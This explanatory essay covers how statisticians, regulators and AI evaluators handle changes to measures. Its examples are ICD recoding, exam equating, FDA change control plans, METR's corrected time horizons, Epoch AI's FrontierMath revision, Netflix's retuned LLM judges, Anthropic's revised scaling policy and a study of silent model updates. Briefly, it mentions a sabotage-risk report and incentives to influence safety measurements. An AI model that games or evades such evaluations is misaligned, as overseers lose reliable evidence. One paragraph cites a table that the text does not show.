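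### How statisticians bridge a break in a series

Official statisticians have long had to publish trends that span changes in their definitions. In 1999 the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases for classifying causes of death. The National Center for Health Statistics recoded death certificates from 1996 under the new rules and compared the results with the original coding. For each cause, the comparability ratio is the number of deaths under the new rules divided by the number under the old. Multiplying an old count by this ratio estimates the count under the new rules.

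| | Influenza and pneumonia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 1998, old rules | 91,871 | 22,725 |
| Comparability ratio | 0.6982 | 1.5536 |
| Deaths in 1998, adjusted | 64,144 | 35,306 |
| Deaths in 1999, new rules | 63,730 | 44,536 |
| Change without adjustment | −31% | +96% |
| Change with adjustment | −0.6% | +26% |

Recorded deaths from pneumonia fell by almost a third, but nearly all of the fall came from new coding rules, which more often treated pneumonia as a consequence of another illness on the death certificate. Recorded deaths from Alzheimer's disease almost doubled, but the increase was only about 25% after adjustment for the coding change.

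A ratio measured on one set of cases may not fit another. In the four-entry table above, the old model's ratio is 10.5/8.0, or about 1.31. Multiplying the new model's 7.0% by this ratio gives 9.2%, close to the actual 9.0% under the new evaluator. In the earlier table, the new model's risk fell from 10% to 5% under the new evaluator, but the old model's ratio would have predicted 8.75%. The method works when both models make similar kinds of mistake, which a developer cannot assume after training a model against the new evaluator.

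Exam boards face a harder version of this problem, because this year's candidates never sat last year's paper and nobody can rescore their answers. Boards often put some of the same questions in both papers. Suppose each paper has 100 questions, 20 of them shared. Last year's candidates averaged 70 marks overall and 14 on the shared questions, while this year's averaged 66 and 15. This year's group seems stronger because it did better on the shared questions, although its total is lower. If one extra mark on the shared questions usually goes with five extra marks overall, this year's group would have averaged about 75 on the old paper, so the new paper is about 9 marks harder. The estimate fails if the shared questions leaked, because this year's group could then score higher on them without being stronger.

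### Changes approved in advance

Regulators have a different concern. They certify a product at one time, and the developer then wants to keep improving it.

Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. A manufacturer does not need to apply again for a change consistent with its approved plan. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates reach users.

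For example, a manufacturer's plan might allow it to retrain a cancer detector as long as the new version finds at least 90% of cancers on a reserved test set. If a new version finds 92%, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If the next version finds only 88%, the manufacturer cannot lower the requirement to 85% or stop counting the smallest tumours, because the metric and the acceptance criteria are part of the approved plan. Under the guidance, changing the plan generally requires a new submission. The plan therefore allows changes to the model while keeping the performance measure fixed, much like the automated gates that keep their evaluator outside the system's control.

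The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. The description must explain how the system will keep complying with the Act's requirements.

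A change in performance is a change in how well the system scores, and the exemption does not mention changes to how the provider calculates the score. Article 9 does require testing against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and Article 15 requires providers to declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the AI system. Suppose the supplier of a lender's credit model started counting loans as bad when they were 90 days overdue instead of 30 in its accuracy tests, without changing the model. The declared error rate might fall considerably, and the supplier would have to correct its documentation, but arguably it would not need a new assessment.

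These duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. An EU amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### METR's correction of its time horizons

AI evaluation has no regulator of this kind, so how changes to measures are handled depends on the practices of the organisations that run the tests. Two corrections in 2026 came from independent evaluators.

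METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on about 230 tasks. The probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the software was meant to find the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the data, but until 3 March 2026 it also subtracted a penalty of $\beta^2$, which made every curve too shallow.

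For a strong model, a shallower curve usually means a longer horizon. If a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of $2\times4^{1/\beta}$ hours, which is 8.0 hours when $\beta=1$ and 9.3 hours when $\beta=0.9$. Few tasks are long enough for the strongest models to fail consistently, so little data constrains the far end of the curve. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6's new horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes.

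METR disclosed both formulas and charted the old and new results for every model. Its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the date of the correction and links to the analysis code and raw data. Because the correction changed only the calculation, METR could apply it to stored results, and the corrected figures are comparable with one another. Anyone with the data can restore the old method by changing one setting. Comparing figures published before March with those published after can mislead. For example, if the correction lowered one model's horizon from 10 hours to 8, a later model with a corrected horizon of 10 hours would appear to match the first model's original figure, but its horizon would be 25% longer.

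Results are harder to compare across an earlier change by METR. In January, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite. The tracker keeps the old series available beside the new one.

The March correction has a justification that does not depend on its effect, since the software was not doing what METR had said it did. Many other choices are open to reasonable disagreement, and METR tested several of them on Opus 4.6:

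| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjustment for errors in estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Both of these changes | 5 h 20 min |

The adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain, because it extrapolates from the effect of adding errors to the effect of removing them. METR kept its standard method and published the alternatives as a sensitivity analysis. Switching to one of them after seeing this table would have raised the problem of choosing a metric by its result.

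The same analysis also found that better results can lower the measure. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A developer could therefore make a model more reliable and see its headline score fall, even with a frozen evaluator.

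### Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. Epoch AI gave this reason for the change a month before it released the corrected benchmark.

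The revised version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it changed the two parts of the benchmark as follows:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems (42%). It gave the new version its own number and kept the old version available, so readers can tell which version a score refers to. Comparing two models fairly still requires scores for both on the same version.

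Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that Epoch AI calculated new scores for some notable models. All of these scores rose, and the rankings stayed broadly similar. That pattern fits an answer key with errors that had lowered every model's score. Models without a new score are missing from the new series.

The 203 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged could serve as shared questions, like questions that appear in two exam papers. They are not a random selection, since problems that are easier to state and check may be less likely to contain errors. Where Epoch AI changed only a reference answer, it could rescore stored responses, but models would need to attempt reworded problems again.

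Epoch AI does not develop the models it tests, but it is not fully separate from the companies that do. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, and Epoch AI discloses both facts.

### Retuning a judge in a live service

Companies that use AI judges in their products may need to change them much more often. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Netflix that wrote short explanations for film and series recommendations. AI judges checked hundreds of thousands of explanations a week and blocked those that failed. During the tests, people rated about 300 explanations a week. If the judges' agreement with these ratings fell too far, the system retuned the judges' rubrics, and a person reviewed the change before it took effect.

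The reviewers work for the company whose product the judges assess, so their review guards against mistakes more than against self-interest. The procedure also adds the newly rated explanations to the benchmark, so to compare two versions of a judge, the team would need to score both on the same edition of the benchmark.

Kong and colleagues suggest that a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass indicates a fault in the system that writes the explanations. That inference holds only if the judge has not changed. On one criterion, retuning made the judge better at catching bad explanations but also more likely to reject good ones, which would lower the pass rate even if the explanations stayed the same.

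### Anthropic's change to its decision rule

A measurement affects decisions only if somebody has a rule for acting on it. Suppose a company promises to release a model only if its measured risk is below 5%. If the company later raises the limit to 10%, the measurements and generalisation bounds stay the same, but it can now release models that the original promise ruled out.

Anthropic made a change of this kind to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and it committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole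 industry, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It also adds regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets and not hard commitments.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge but this was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. In the policy itself, the company adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

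Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, also report the argument that the old rule discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. If so, a strict decision rule created an incentive to influence the measurement, as JPMorgan's risk limits did.

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic measures. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The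 timing doesn't show that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the company published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk even though the old threshold did not yet require one. But an outside approver would have had good reason to ask for an assessment under both thresholds.

Williams and Freund object that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also note that some people have lost trust in the company's commitments. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they compare to "grading its own homework". They came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it, because existing safeguards stayed in place, the old policy already had an escape clause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to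 a promise that the company would not keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in his personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although readers could easily think it had bound itself.

That defence describes the text accurately, but it also shows that a rule gives little protection when the party it binds can rewrite it. Anthropic keeps the old versions online and explains each revision, so outsiders can see what changed. In April, version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This adds a check on how the company applies the policy. The closest equivalent to scoring with both evaluators would be to state what the old policy would have required for each new model. The Risk Reports do part of this, since Anthropic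 says they will address gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

### Which model did the evaluation cover?

All these comparisons assume that people know which model produced each score, but outsiders usually can't confirm this for commercial AI services. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. For all nine, they found no complete public chain of evidence linking a safety evaluation to the exact version that customers receive.

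| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Give models dated or numbered identifiers | 9 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Name the exact version evaluated | 1 |
| Let outsiders verify that the served version is the evaluated one | 0 |

Only Anthropic named the version, and only in part, because some of its reported figures were the highest across several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gave the general names of two variants but not the dated version that produced the results, although customers could request a version by date.

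A provider can also change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The same model can behave differently on two services because of the software around it. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service does not apply.

The study used only public documents and ordinary customer access, so it does not show that any company served a different model from the one it evaluated. One person did the scoring, although a co-author later audited the evidence. Independent testing could fill some of the gap, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

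Abraham and Bucknall argue that it is technically feasible to link an evaluation to the model version that a service is running. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the code can later check whether a service is running the same version.
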